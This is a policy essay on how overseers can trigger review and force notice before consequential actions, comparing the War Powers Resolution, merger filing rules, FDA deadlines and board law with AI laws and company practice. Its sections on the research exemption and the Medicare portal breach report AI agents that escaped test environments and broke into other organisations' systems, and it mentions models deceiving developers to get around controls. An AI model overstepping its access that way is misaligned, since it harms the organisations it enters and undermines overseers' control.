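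### What presidents put in their reports

The Congressional Research Service counted 168 reports that presidents sent Congress under the War Powers Resolution from 1975 to March 2017. Only one cited the clause that starts the resolution's 60-day limit on military action without congressional approval. President Ford filed that report in 1975, after U.S. forces had finished recapturing the merchant ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodian forces.

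Using New York University's dataset, Bridgeman analysed 105 reports up to the end of 2019 and found that 38 involved actual or imminent hostilities. The Congressional Research Service's total is different mainly because it covers reports under the Resolution generally, while the university's researchers counted only initial reports, which are due within 48 hours. The law also requires updates at least every six months while an operation continues, but the researchers put these in a separate file, as the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Methodology* explains.

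The Congressional Research Service arrived at the figure of one by recording what presidents cited, whereas the university's researchers arrived at 38 by judging from each report's text what had happened. The researchers followed the executive's own interpretation of hostilities as far as they could, and even on those terms presidents described hostilities dozens of times while naming the clause once. The House committee's broader reading would probably give a number above 38.

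The 60 days still run by law if a report omits the clause, because they also count from the date when a report was "required to be submitted". But Congress then has to prove that a report was required. In 17 of the 38 cases the fighting lasted only a day or two and the question never arose. In nearly all the others, the president gave no expected end date beyond the completion of the mission.

Courts have been unwilling to settle such disputes. In 1982 a judge declined to decide whether American military advisers in El Salvador faced hostilities and left Congress and the president to determine the facts. In 1987 another judge dismissed a suit over the Tanker War, finding that the members of Congress who brought it had a dispute "primarily with fellow legislators".

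Congress has only once declared by law that the trigger had been met, over the Marines in Lebanon in 1983. To get President Reagan's signature, it had to authorise them to stay for another 18 months. After the invasion of Grenada that autumn, both houses voted by large majorities that the clause applied, but in separate measures that never became law. The troops left within the time limit anyway. A trigger is therefore much stronger if someone other than the insiders can declare that it has been met, without their consent. In a company, that power could go to the board's safety committee or to an outside assessor whom management can't dismiss.

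### How AI laws define the model, the developer and the event

The first rules for advanced AI use the number of calculations that went into training a model as a measure of how powerful it is likely to be, rather than relying on a single undefined word. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all take this approach. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's closely, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

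| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | General-purpose models, with stricter duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much as in California |
| Developer | Any provider that places such a model on the EU market | Anyone who trains such a model, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
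| Main event | First supply for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, paid or free | Making a new or "substantially modified" model available to a third party | Much as in California |

Under these definitions, a company can more easily dispute whether a triggering event has occurred than whether the model or developer is covered. It can hardly deny its revenue, but it has some choice over what counts as making a model available.

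**Internal use** mostly does not count as the main event that triggers oversight. In California, a company does not "deploy" a model by giving it to its own staff, so it owes no public report at that point. SB 53 does require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, counting a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for purposes such as training and evaluation. In the EU, the recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) exclude models that a company uses for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's commercial software might meet that condition, but the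 company would be the first to judge whether it does.

Calling a release a "research preview" does not exempt it. A free preview that anyone can use is still available to third parties, and the EU definition expressly covers free supply. Limited access can also count, since in California one outside customer is enough. However, California's SB 53 excludes giving a model to outsiders for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it. Without this exclusion, a company would trigger the law by sending a model to independent safety testers. But a company could also use the exclusion to cover two hundred paying customers by calling them evaluators and asking for comments. Overseers could check whether the outsiders use the model in their ordinary work and whether the company would withdraw their access if they reported nothing.

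**Updates** trigger oversight in California if the new version is "substantially modified", which the law doesn't define. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-6.1 Astra looked like a minor update, yet OpenAI cancelled it because it behaved worse than its predecessor. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later versions built on the same large training run as one model. Developers therefore can't escape their duties by renaming a model, but even a much-changed version doesn't count as new to the market.

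A board could explain "substantially modified" with a few examples that consider both the proportion of change and its absolute size. The House committee did this for the War Powers Resolution's clause on forces that "substantially enlarge" an existing deployment. A thousand more soldiers would be substantial at Guantánamo Bay, which had 4,000, but not in Europe, which had about 300,000. Doubling an embassy guard from five Marines to ten would not count.

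### The research exemption and the escaped agents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes questions from the European Commission about how the companies test and contain their models. It also reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research.

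Their argument has real support in the Act's wording. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. These exclusions fit the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI had not yet released the models involved.

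But the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A company can reply that it planned a simulated test, and that an agent's escape doesn't turn it into a real-world one. This is a natural reading, because the definition concerns how the company set up the test. Oddly, it also means that the worse a company is at containing its agents, the more harm they can do outside under an exemption meant for laboratory work.

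Other parts of the Act count against the lawyers' argument. Providers of models with systemic risk must deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen during training. If the tested model came from the same training run as one already on sale, the Commission's guidelines would support treating both as a single model, which would make the exemption harder to claim. The argument is therefore strongest for an entirely new model and weak for a new version of an existing one.

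A narrower exemption would protect research without covering agents that escape. It could apply only until an agent reaches a system outside the test environment that the company described beforehand. Companies would then have a reason to describe that environment carefully and monitor its boundaries.

### Labels, thresholds and effects

A trigger can rest on a label, such as "hostilities", "deployment" or "research". Labels can cover things that lawmakers didn't foresee, and they let overseers respond to an action's purpose, but insiders may try to avoid them by renaming what they are doing. The best protection is to define the label by observable facts. *The War Powers Resolution and the Concept of Hostilities* proposes that hostilities should include situations where American troops use lethal force as well as those where they are its targets. Under that definition, the boat strikes would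 count however far away the ships were.

A measurable threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, is much harder to evade by renaming an action. But it gives insiders a reason to stay just below the line or to split an action into parts that each fall short. SB 53 prevents some of this by counting the computing used for later modifications as well as the original training, and by including affiliated companies' revenue. Merger law has similar problems with thresholds based on deal size. Thresholds can also go out of date without any evasion. If a model takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today and better methods halve the computing needed, an equally capable model will take 0.75 × 10²⁶ and the law will not cover it.

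Small updates can get past a threshold just as the separate reports from the Persian Gulf got past the 60-day limit. Suppose a board reviews any update that raises a model's score on a hacking test by more than 10%. Management releases four updates that each raise the score by 8%. None needs a review, but together they raise the score by about 36% (1.08⁴ ≈ 1.36). If the board instead compares each update with the last version it reviewed, the second update triggers a review, because the score has risen by nearly 17%. The same rule would stop a company from avoiding a limit of 1,000 new users by adding 900 at a time.

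A trigger based on effects depends on what the system does or could do, so it is closest to what overseers care about. If it requires actual harm, it comes too late to prevent a fait accompli and can miss serious warnings. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, so that clause would not cover an agent that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but not when this happens in an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.

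A trigger based on dangerous abilities can work before launch, as OpenAI's "Critical" rating did for GPT-6 Astra. But it depends on testing, and insiders can avoid the trigger by testing late or not very hard, so its reliability depends on how independent the testers are. A simple threshold can help by setting which models must be tested, so that a company can't avoid a bad result by not testing.

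For an AI company, the board could require a report whenever a model crosses a computing threshold, gains its first users outside the research team or reaches an agreed level of ability, whichever comes first. The board would then choose which cases to review in full. US presidents' behaviour suggests that company insiders will comply with the reporting requirement. Of the 105 reports in the New York University dataset, 66 concerned deployments or enlargements without hostilities. These don't start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock, and presidents have had little reason to fight over the clauses that cover them. Management is more likely to dispute whichever decision can stop a launch, so that decision should not depend on management's description of its own product. In a doubtful case, the model should count as covered until the board or its assessor decides otherwise. This will produce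 some unnecessary reports, and the board will need staff to read them if it can't read them all itself.

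## Requiring notice and a wait before the launch

Once an action meets the trigger, insiders have to tell the overseers, and the timing matters a great deal. Under the War Powers Resolution, the president has 48 hours after forces enter hostilities to notify Congress. By then the troops have landed or the bombs have fallen, so Congress can no longer refuse the operation and can only end it and accept the losses that come with reversing it.

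Bridgeman finds that every president after Nixon appears to have largely complied with the duty to report, although some administrations argued that the 60-day limit infringed the president's powers. Presidents have more reason to resist the limit, because obeying it may mean they have to end an operation that they could continue after filing a report.

The Resolution also requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025). It sets no minimum notice period, and the president judges what is possible. In April 1986, President Reagan met congressional leaders about bombing Libya when the aircraft were already on their way. He had a fair reason to tell them late, because a leak could have killed the aircrews. A company's management rarely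 has such a reason to delay telling its board about a product launch.

### Why merger law moved notice to before the deal

American merger law once had the same weakness. The government could challenge a merger that reduced competition, but companies did not have to announce one in advance. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes the resulting "midnight mergers", in which rival firms combined quietly and hoped their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time officials found out.

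Two companies can be very hard to separate once they have combined factories, staff and customer lists. The government sued El Paso Natural Gas in 1957 over its purchase of a pipeline company. The Supreme Court ruled the purchase illegal in 1964, but El Paso did not give up the business until 1974, so it kept most of what it wanted from the deal for 17 years after the lawsuit began.

Since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the parties to a merger above a certain size have had to file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the deal. If officials want to know more, they send a "second request" for documents and data. This normally extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied, so companies that are slow to answer delay their own deal.

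If the agencies do nothing, the merger goes ahead, and to block it, they generally have to persuade a court. The Act is therefore a disapproval rule, which usually favours insiders. It still gives the agencies a real chance to decide, because the companies cannot merge while officials review the filing. The burden on companies is also fairly light, because in most years the agencies send a second request for fewer than one filing in twenty, so nearly every deal faces only the short wait.

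The wait is useful even when nobody wants to forbid the deal. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) notes that companies usually restructure challenged American mergers instead of abandoning them. For instance, a supermarket chain might sell some shops in towns where it would otherwise have no competitor. A board with three weeks to consider an AI model could similarly ask for a smaller release or a better safeguard. After the launch, the same request would mean taking something away from customers.

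Merger practice also shows how to handle commitments made in advance. The companies may sign a contract before they file, but it normally makes completion conditional on clearance, so neither side breaks a promise if the government stops the deal. In the earlier example of a promised delivery date, making delivery conditional on the board's approval would have removed most of the loss from refusing the launch. The customer would probably want a lower price in return for the uncertainty, but the discount is worth giving because it leaves the board free to refuse.

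The Act also forbids "gun-jumping", or taking control of the other business before the wait is over. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million after the buyers took over some of the target's operations early, including its drilling plans. An AI company could do something similar by giving a new model to half its staff while the board was still reading the test results. A board's waiting rule therefore has to list what management may not do during the wait.

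A wait does not guarantee a good decision. The FTC received notice of Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012, used the waiting period to examine it, and raised no objection. Eight years later it sued to undo the purchase, and in November 2025 it lost. The judge found that the company, now called Meta, did not have a monopoly in the market at that time.

### What companies did when the notice requirement went away

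In 2001 Congress created something close to an experiment when it raised the reporting threshold for mergers from $15 million to $50 million, as *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* explains. Congress reasoned that small deals seldom threaten competition, so exempting them would save money and time, according to *Stealth Mergers* (2024). Filings fell from 4,926 in the 2000 fiscal year to 1,187 in 2002, partly because the dot-com boom had ended.

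*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) separated the effect of the new rule from the effect of the economy with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that a rule affects with the change in a similar group that it doesn't. The study compared mergers that had become exempt with larger ones that companies still had to report. A recession would reduce both, so if their numbers diverged after 2001, the exemption was the likely reason. Whether the merging firms were competitors also mattered, because antitrust officials mostly worry about mergers between rivals. Firms in unrelated businesses had little to fear from review before 2001, so they gained little from the exemption.

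Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. The law against anticompetitive mergers had not changed, and officials could still sue over small ones, but they no longer heard about them in time. The duty to give notice had evidently been deterring companies from deals they expected the agencies to question, including many that officials never had to challenge.

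Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that an increase in mergers between competitors is not evidence of harm, since two small rivals may merge to save money and customers may benefit. This is a sound objection to using the 2019 study as proof of higher prices, but later research on American dialysis clinics did find harm in that industry. Microeconomic Insights reports that dialysis mergers exempt from notice almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse, while the agencies policed the reported ones effectively. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of about $10 million. Dialysis is an unusually bad case because patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far for it, so the 200-to-1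 ratio of benefits to costs would be much lower in most industries.

The threshold has kept rising, reaching $126.4 million in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) notes that the FTC updates it every year and that the vast majority of deals at that time went unreviewed. The research behind that article, by Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold, which suggests that companies adjust prices and terms to stay under it.

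The dialysis result is a reason to require notice of small AI updates as well as major models. A one-page notice of each small update would take a few hours to write.

### Deadlines that fall on the reviewer

A waiting period puts pressure on the people who want to act, but many procedures instead set a deadline for the people who have to judge. One example is the American approval rule for drugs, under which a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1992, after complaints about slow reviews, Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting time targets. From 1997, the targets were 10 months for a standard application and six months for a priority one, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

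The targets made reviews much faster. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency had promised to meet its targets for 90% of new drugs, but no law obliged it to. It could also meet a target by rejecting a drug or asking for more evidence.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined how the targets affected the FDA's decisions. It used data on the new drugs the agency had reviewed since 1950 to compare the timing of approvals before and after the fee law. After the law, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. They also had 4.4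 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label.

These figures are imprecise because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be modest or very large. The pattern may also arise because difficult drugs take longest to judge, so their reviews tend to finish near the deadline. The comparison group partly addresses this, because it included drugs that the FDA approved after missing a deadline, and those were presumably at least as difficult.

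The FDA disagreed with the study from the start, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. FDA staff then disputed the data in a letter to the journal. The authors replied with a corrected analysis but stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues used a larger set of safety measures and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They also found signs that the deadlines had cut short the last stage of deliberation.

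Faster review may still have been right overall. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to medicines under the fee law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn cost at most 56,000. An agency can be right to work faster and still make worse decisions in the last weeks before a deadline.

For AI, the most important thing about a deadline is its effect on the reviewer. If a company sets a launch date and gives its testers whatever time is left, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, all the pressure falls on the testers rather than on the people who chose the date. A board could copy the second request and start the review period only when the testers have a finished model and the information they asked for. A team that delivers its model two weeks late would then launch two weeks late. Reviewers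 could still be too slow, so the board should set a target for them as well, but if they miss it, the chair should ask why rather than let the launch go ahead automatically.

### A board with one short meeting

A deadline can rush directors too. In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, negotiated its sale to the financier Jay Pritzker at $55 a share. Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for that Saturday without telling most of the directors what it was about. At the meeting he spoke for 20 minutes, and after about two hours the directors approved the sale without a written summary or a study of what the company was worth. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at an opera function, though neither he nor the directors had read it.

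In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held by three votes to two that the directors had been grossly negligent. Courts normally leave business decisions alone under the "business judgment rule", but the majority held that the rule protects only directors who have informed themselves first. It faulted the board for deciding without prior notice and "without the exigency of a crisis or emergency". Directors may rely on reports from management, but the court held that a short speech by someone who had not studied the terms did not count as a report. The directors faced personal liability, and the parties settled for $23.5 million.

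The decision shocked company lawyers, and it has a weakness. The offer was nearly 50% above the market price, and the dissenting judges thought that experienced directors who knew the business well could recognise a good offer in an afternoon. Boards reacted by buying outside opinions that a price was fair. Some of these opinions are careful analyses, while others serve mainly to protect the directors if they are sued.

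In 1986, Delaware softened the consequences by letting shareholders adopt a clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Such clauses became standard. In *Lyondell v. Ryan* (2009), directors had approved a sale worth about $13 billion in less than a week. The same court found that even if they should have done more, they had not acted in bad faith, so they owed no damages.

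OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies are both Delaware corporations, so a director who approves a release after one rushed meeting is unlikely to pay damages personally. Shareholders also usually bring such cases, and the people harmed by a dangerous model may own no shares. *Van Gorkom* is more useful as a description of what an informed decision needs than as a threat. A company can put the same requirements into its own rules, for instance by making any launch vote invalid unless the directors received the test results a fixed number of days earlier. Directors could then cite the rule to refuse a Saturday meeting, without accusing the chief executive of anything.

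### What AI laws require before release and after harm

Some duties in the AI laws described earlier apply before or at a release, and the others apply after something has gone wrong.

| | Before or at release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a report on the model before deploying it or at the same time | Tell the state within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
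| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Tell the state within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

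The right-hand column contains most of the precise deadlines. These duties are worth having because prompt reports let victims protect themselves and help overseers judge the next release. But the reports come too late for overseers to stop a launch before it happens.

The middle column is weaker than it looks because none of these rules requires a company to wait between giving notice and launching. A Californian developer can comply by publishing its report at the moment it releases the model to the public, and OpenAI released its safety document for GPT-6 Astra on launch day. Signatories of the European code can send the full report up to 15 business days late if they supply an interim version on time. The Commission can receive the EU's computing notice months before anyone can buy the model, but it learns from the notice only that a powerful model is coming, not what tests will find.

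Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a waiting period. It will not use a new model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called this an experiment and said the period might grow longer. The wait covers the first use inside the company, a stage that the laws mostly leave out. It also addresses a particular difficulty in reversing a decision to use a model, because a flawed model may already have influenced a successor it helped to design.

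The rule restricts only one kind of use, and management can repeal it. The 14-day wait also achieves little unless somebody independent examines the model during it, so the company could send its test results to the board and an outside assessor on the first day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed principles for a federal law. By Constantin's account, one of them would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally.

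AI companies could bear a mandatory wait. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, without any incident forcing it to. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it is for a company that delays alone. A law that made all the American companies wait 30 days would leave them in the same order, at least until foreign competitors caught up.

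### The Medicare portal breach

A 2026 incident in Australia shows how long notice can take when it depends on goodwill. On June 19, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. The company was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

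Emails and messages tabled in Australia's parliament allow a fairly exact account of the delay, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days after the breach, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, another 29 days later.
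- The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours afterwards.
- The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard nine days after the email, and 92 days after the breach.

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). His criticism is fair, but a reporting deadline would have cut only part of the delay. The Californian and New York deadlines do not cover the time before a company notices what its agent did. If a 15-day deadline had started running on August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27 instead of September 10. A 72-hour deadline would have moved the date to August 15. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before that period began.

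The American laws would probably not have helped Australia. California's clause on loss of control applies only if someone is killed or injured, and both states' laws require the report to go to their own officials, not to the organisation whose computers the agent entered. A useful rule would also require notice to the victim.

The Australian government caused some of the delay because it had no obvious place for a company to report that its AI had broken in. The email also did not make the problem easy to recognise. It described a "security vulnerability" that a model had "identified", which is how a researcher might report a weakness before anyone had used it. An official in a hurry could have missed that the model had also read program files and written a test file to the server. Overseers who want prompt notice should name the person who receives it and specify what its first line must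 contain.

On September 4, the chair of a British parliamentary committee raised the same gap in a letter to the minister for AI about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), published by the House of Commons, she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least three weeks, and it told Australia six days later.

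### What a notice has to contain

Insiders can notify overseers on time but give them too little information to decide. The War Powers Resolution requires presidents to report why military action was necessary, the legal authority for it, and its estimated scope and duration. Bridgeman writes that the information in these reports is often ambiguous and sometimes incomplete, and two reports named no domestic legal authority. The Resolution sets no penalty for a vague report.

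Merger law relies less on what companies choose to write. Along with their filing, the companies must submit certain studies and reports that their officers and directors used to evaluate the deal's effect on competition. These documents are harder to slant because the people who wrote them needed them to be right. A board could similarly ask for the test results and internal memos that management read before proposing a launch date, including any that argued against that date.

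Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up its own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August 2026 said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two. It added that this was more likely too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence was a defensible summary, but it left out what an overseer would most want to know, that the answer was too close to call.

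Outsiders learned this because METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had read the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. When a company reports that it is below a threshold, overseers should require its estimate, the range around it and the main reasons for doubt.

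METR's wider study had a different problem, which was that Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data, and METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers to speed up. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the problem METR was studying.

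The terms of the review limited the damage from redactions. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the published text is incomplete and roughly what is missing, although they cannot check the conclusion.

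Other reviews have been more restricted. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and 10 business days of access to the model. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. In that time, reviewers can run a few tests of their own, but they have to trust the company's figures for everything else. An overseer reading such a summary should ask to see the first draft.

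A company can redact a report for the public and still show overseers the full text. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. The company refused on December 4. In its letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing the material but asked for a copy in confidence by December 11.

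The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 keeps merger filings confidential. Officials may publish them only as part of a case, but the Act expressly leaves Congress and its committees free to obtain them. The European code of practice similarly asks signatories to give the AI Office unredacted model reports unless national security law requires redactions. Anthropic's worry about leaks is a stronger reason to withhold information from a committee of politicians than from a regulator used to handling trade secrets. It is no reason to withhold information from its own directors, who already owe the company a duty of confidence. A board should therefore receive everything the outside assessor saw, along with a list of what management wants to withhold from the public.

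Overseers also need a way to respond to a notice that omits important information. American merger officials can reject a deficient filing, and the waiting period then does not begin until the companies correct it. Such a rule gives insiders in a hurry a reason to submit a complete notice the first time.

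## Setting a deadline that ends unapproved action

Overseers who receive a complete notice may still do nothing, because they disagree, are busy or would rather not take the blame for a decision. The rules then have to determine whether the action continues. The members of Congress who wrote the War Powers Resolution expected their colleagues to be slow and divided, so they gave Congress one way to end a military action by voting and another that needs no vote.

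### The clock and the concurrent resolution

The 60-day clock takes effect without a vote and runs from the president's report or the date when it was due. By the sixtieth day the president must stop using the forces unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation by law, extended the period or been physically unable to meet because of an attack on the United States. The president can add up to 30 days, solely to withdraw the troops, by certifying to Congress that "unavoidable military necessity" requires the extra time for their safety. The clock is therefore a delayed approval rule, under which a president can start a war alone but needs Congress's approval to continue it past the deadline.

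The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2025) describes a timetable that should bring any proposed authorisation to a vote before the 60 days run out. A member must introduce it within the first 30 days, committees must report on it by fixed dates, and each house then has three days to vote. Congress has never fully used this timetable, mostly because it has acted faster under its ordinary rules, but it makes it harder for party leaders to keep a war off the agenda. A board could copy it by letting any two directors force a vote on a system that management has launched without approval.

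The Resolution also lets Congress end hostilities at any time by passing a concurrent resolution. A simple majority in each house is enough, because the measure does not go to the president. This is a disapproval rule, because hostilities continue if Congress does nothing.

In 1983 the Supreme Court undermined this second method in *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration authorities had agreed to let Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, stay in the country after he overstayed his visa. The law allowed either house of Congress to overturn such a decision by itself, and the House of Representatives did so. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only through a measure that passes both houses and then goes to the president to sign or veto. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but never goes to the president, so lawyers widely regard this part of the War Powers Resolution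 as unconstitutional, according to Just Security.

There is a reasonable argument that *Chadha* does not apply to a resolution ending an unauthorised war. In *Chadha*, Congress was trying to control a power that it had given to the attorney general. Congress never gave the president a power to fight unauthorised wars, so a resolution ending one arguably takes no power away from the president. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this argument.

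Congress responded to *Chadha* by creating a fast track in the Senate for joint resolutions that end hostilities. A Senate committee has 10 days to report on a resolution, after which any senator can ask the full Senate to take it up. Debate lasts at most 10 hours. But the president can veto these resolutions, as President Trump did in 2019 after Congress passed one to end American support for the Saudi war in Yemen (DeCamp 2026, *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*).

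In *War Powers Reform*, Waxman (2024) agrees with the scholar Curtis Bradley that *Chadha* has probably made little practical difference. The record supports them up to 2026, because until then Congress had never completed a concurrent resolution of this kind, even in the ten years before the ruling. Still, the case is a warning for anyone drafting a company's rules. Congress had given officials broad powers on the understanding that it could easily overrule them, and the Court removed that check but left the powers in place. A company can guard against this by writing its rules so that management loses its authority to launch if the board committee's right to refuse turns out to be invalid.

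### How many votes it takes

Suppose that all 435 representatives and all 100 senators vote, and that the vice president supports the president when the Senate is tied.

| Rule | What ends the action | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule (the clock) | 218 representatives or 51 senators refuse to authorise it | 218 representatives and 50 senators authorise it, with the vice president's vote |
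| Disapproval rule without a veto (concurrent resolution) | 218 representatives and 51 senators vote to end it | 218 representatives or 50 senators vote against ending it |
| Disapproval rule with a veto (joint resolution) | 290 representatives and 67 senators vote to end it | 146 representatives or 34 senators support the president |

The last row follows from the two-thirds majority that each house needs to override a veto. Two-thirds of 435 is 290, so if 146 representatives support the president, the other 289 are one vote short. In the Senate, 34 supporters leave 66 opponents, one short of the 67 needed.

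If 60% of each house opposes a war (261 representatives and 60 senators), the war ends under the clock and under a concurrent resolution, but continues under a joint resolution. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which takes a majority in both houses. After *Chadha*, a president who is already fighting needs only a little over a third of one house. (The table ignores the filibuster, which normally lets 41 senators block a bill. The Resolution's fast tracks are meant to get around it.)

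The same arithmetic applies to a board. On a board of nine, it takes five directors to approve a launch under an approval rule, or to stop one under a disapproval rule. If stopping it takes two-thirds, six directors must agree, so a chief executive with four loyal directors can keep the system running. A two-thirds requirement for halting a product has much the same effect as giving the chief executive a formal veto over the board, which few companies would do.

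### The Iran war of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other Iranian leaders. President Trump had not obtained Congress's authorisation. He notified Congress on March 2, so the 60 days ended on May 1.

Opponents of the war began forcing votes almost at once. In March, 47 senators voted to end it, and by early May only a handful of Republicans had joined the Democrats. On April 7 Trump ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then told a Senate hearing that the ceasefire had stopped the countdown to the deadline.

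On May 1 Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7 and that the hostilities "have terminated". He acknowledged in the letter that hostilities had begun on February 28, an admission presidents usually avoid. He did not repeat his suggestion from earlier that day that the War Powers Resolution was unconstitutional. That suggestion would have been hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's own record, because its Office of Legal Counsel had accepted in 1980 that Congress could set a 60-day limit and repeated in 1993 that the limit was constitutional "in most circumstances".

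The claim in the letter was reasonable in principle, since a president doesn't need permission to continue a war that has ended, but this war was still going on. Trump himself told an audience on May 1, "We're in a war." The US Navy was still blockading Iran's ports, and the Supreme Court held during the Civil War that a blockade is conclusive evidence of war. On April 19 an American destroyer had fired on an Iranian ship, the *Toushka*, and Marines had seized it. That was arguably not an exchange of fire, because only one side was shooting, but on May 4 American forces shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six speedboats. The next day General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, said that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

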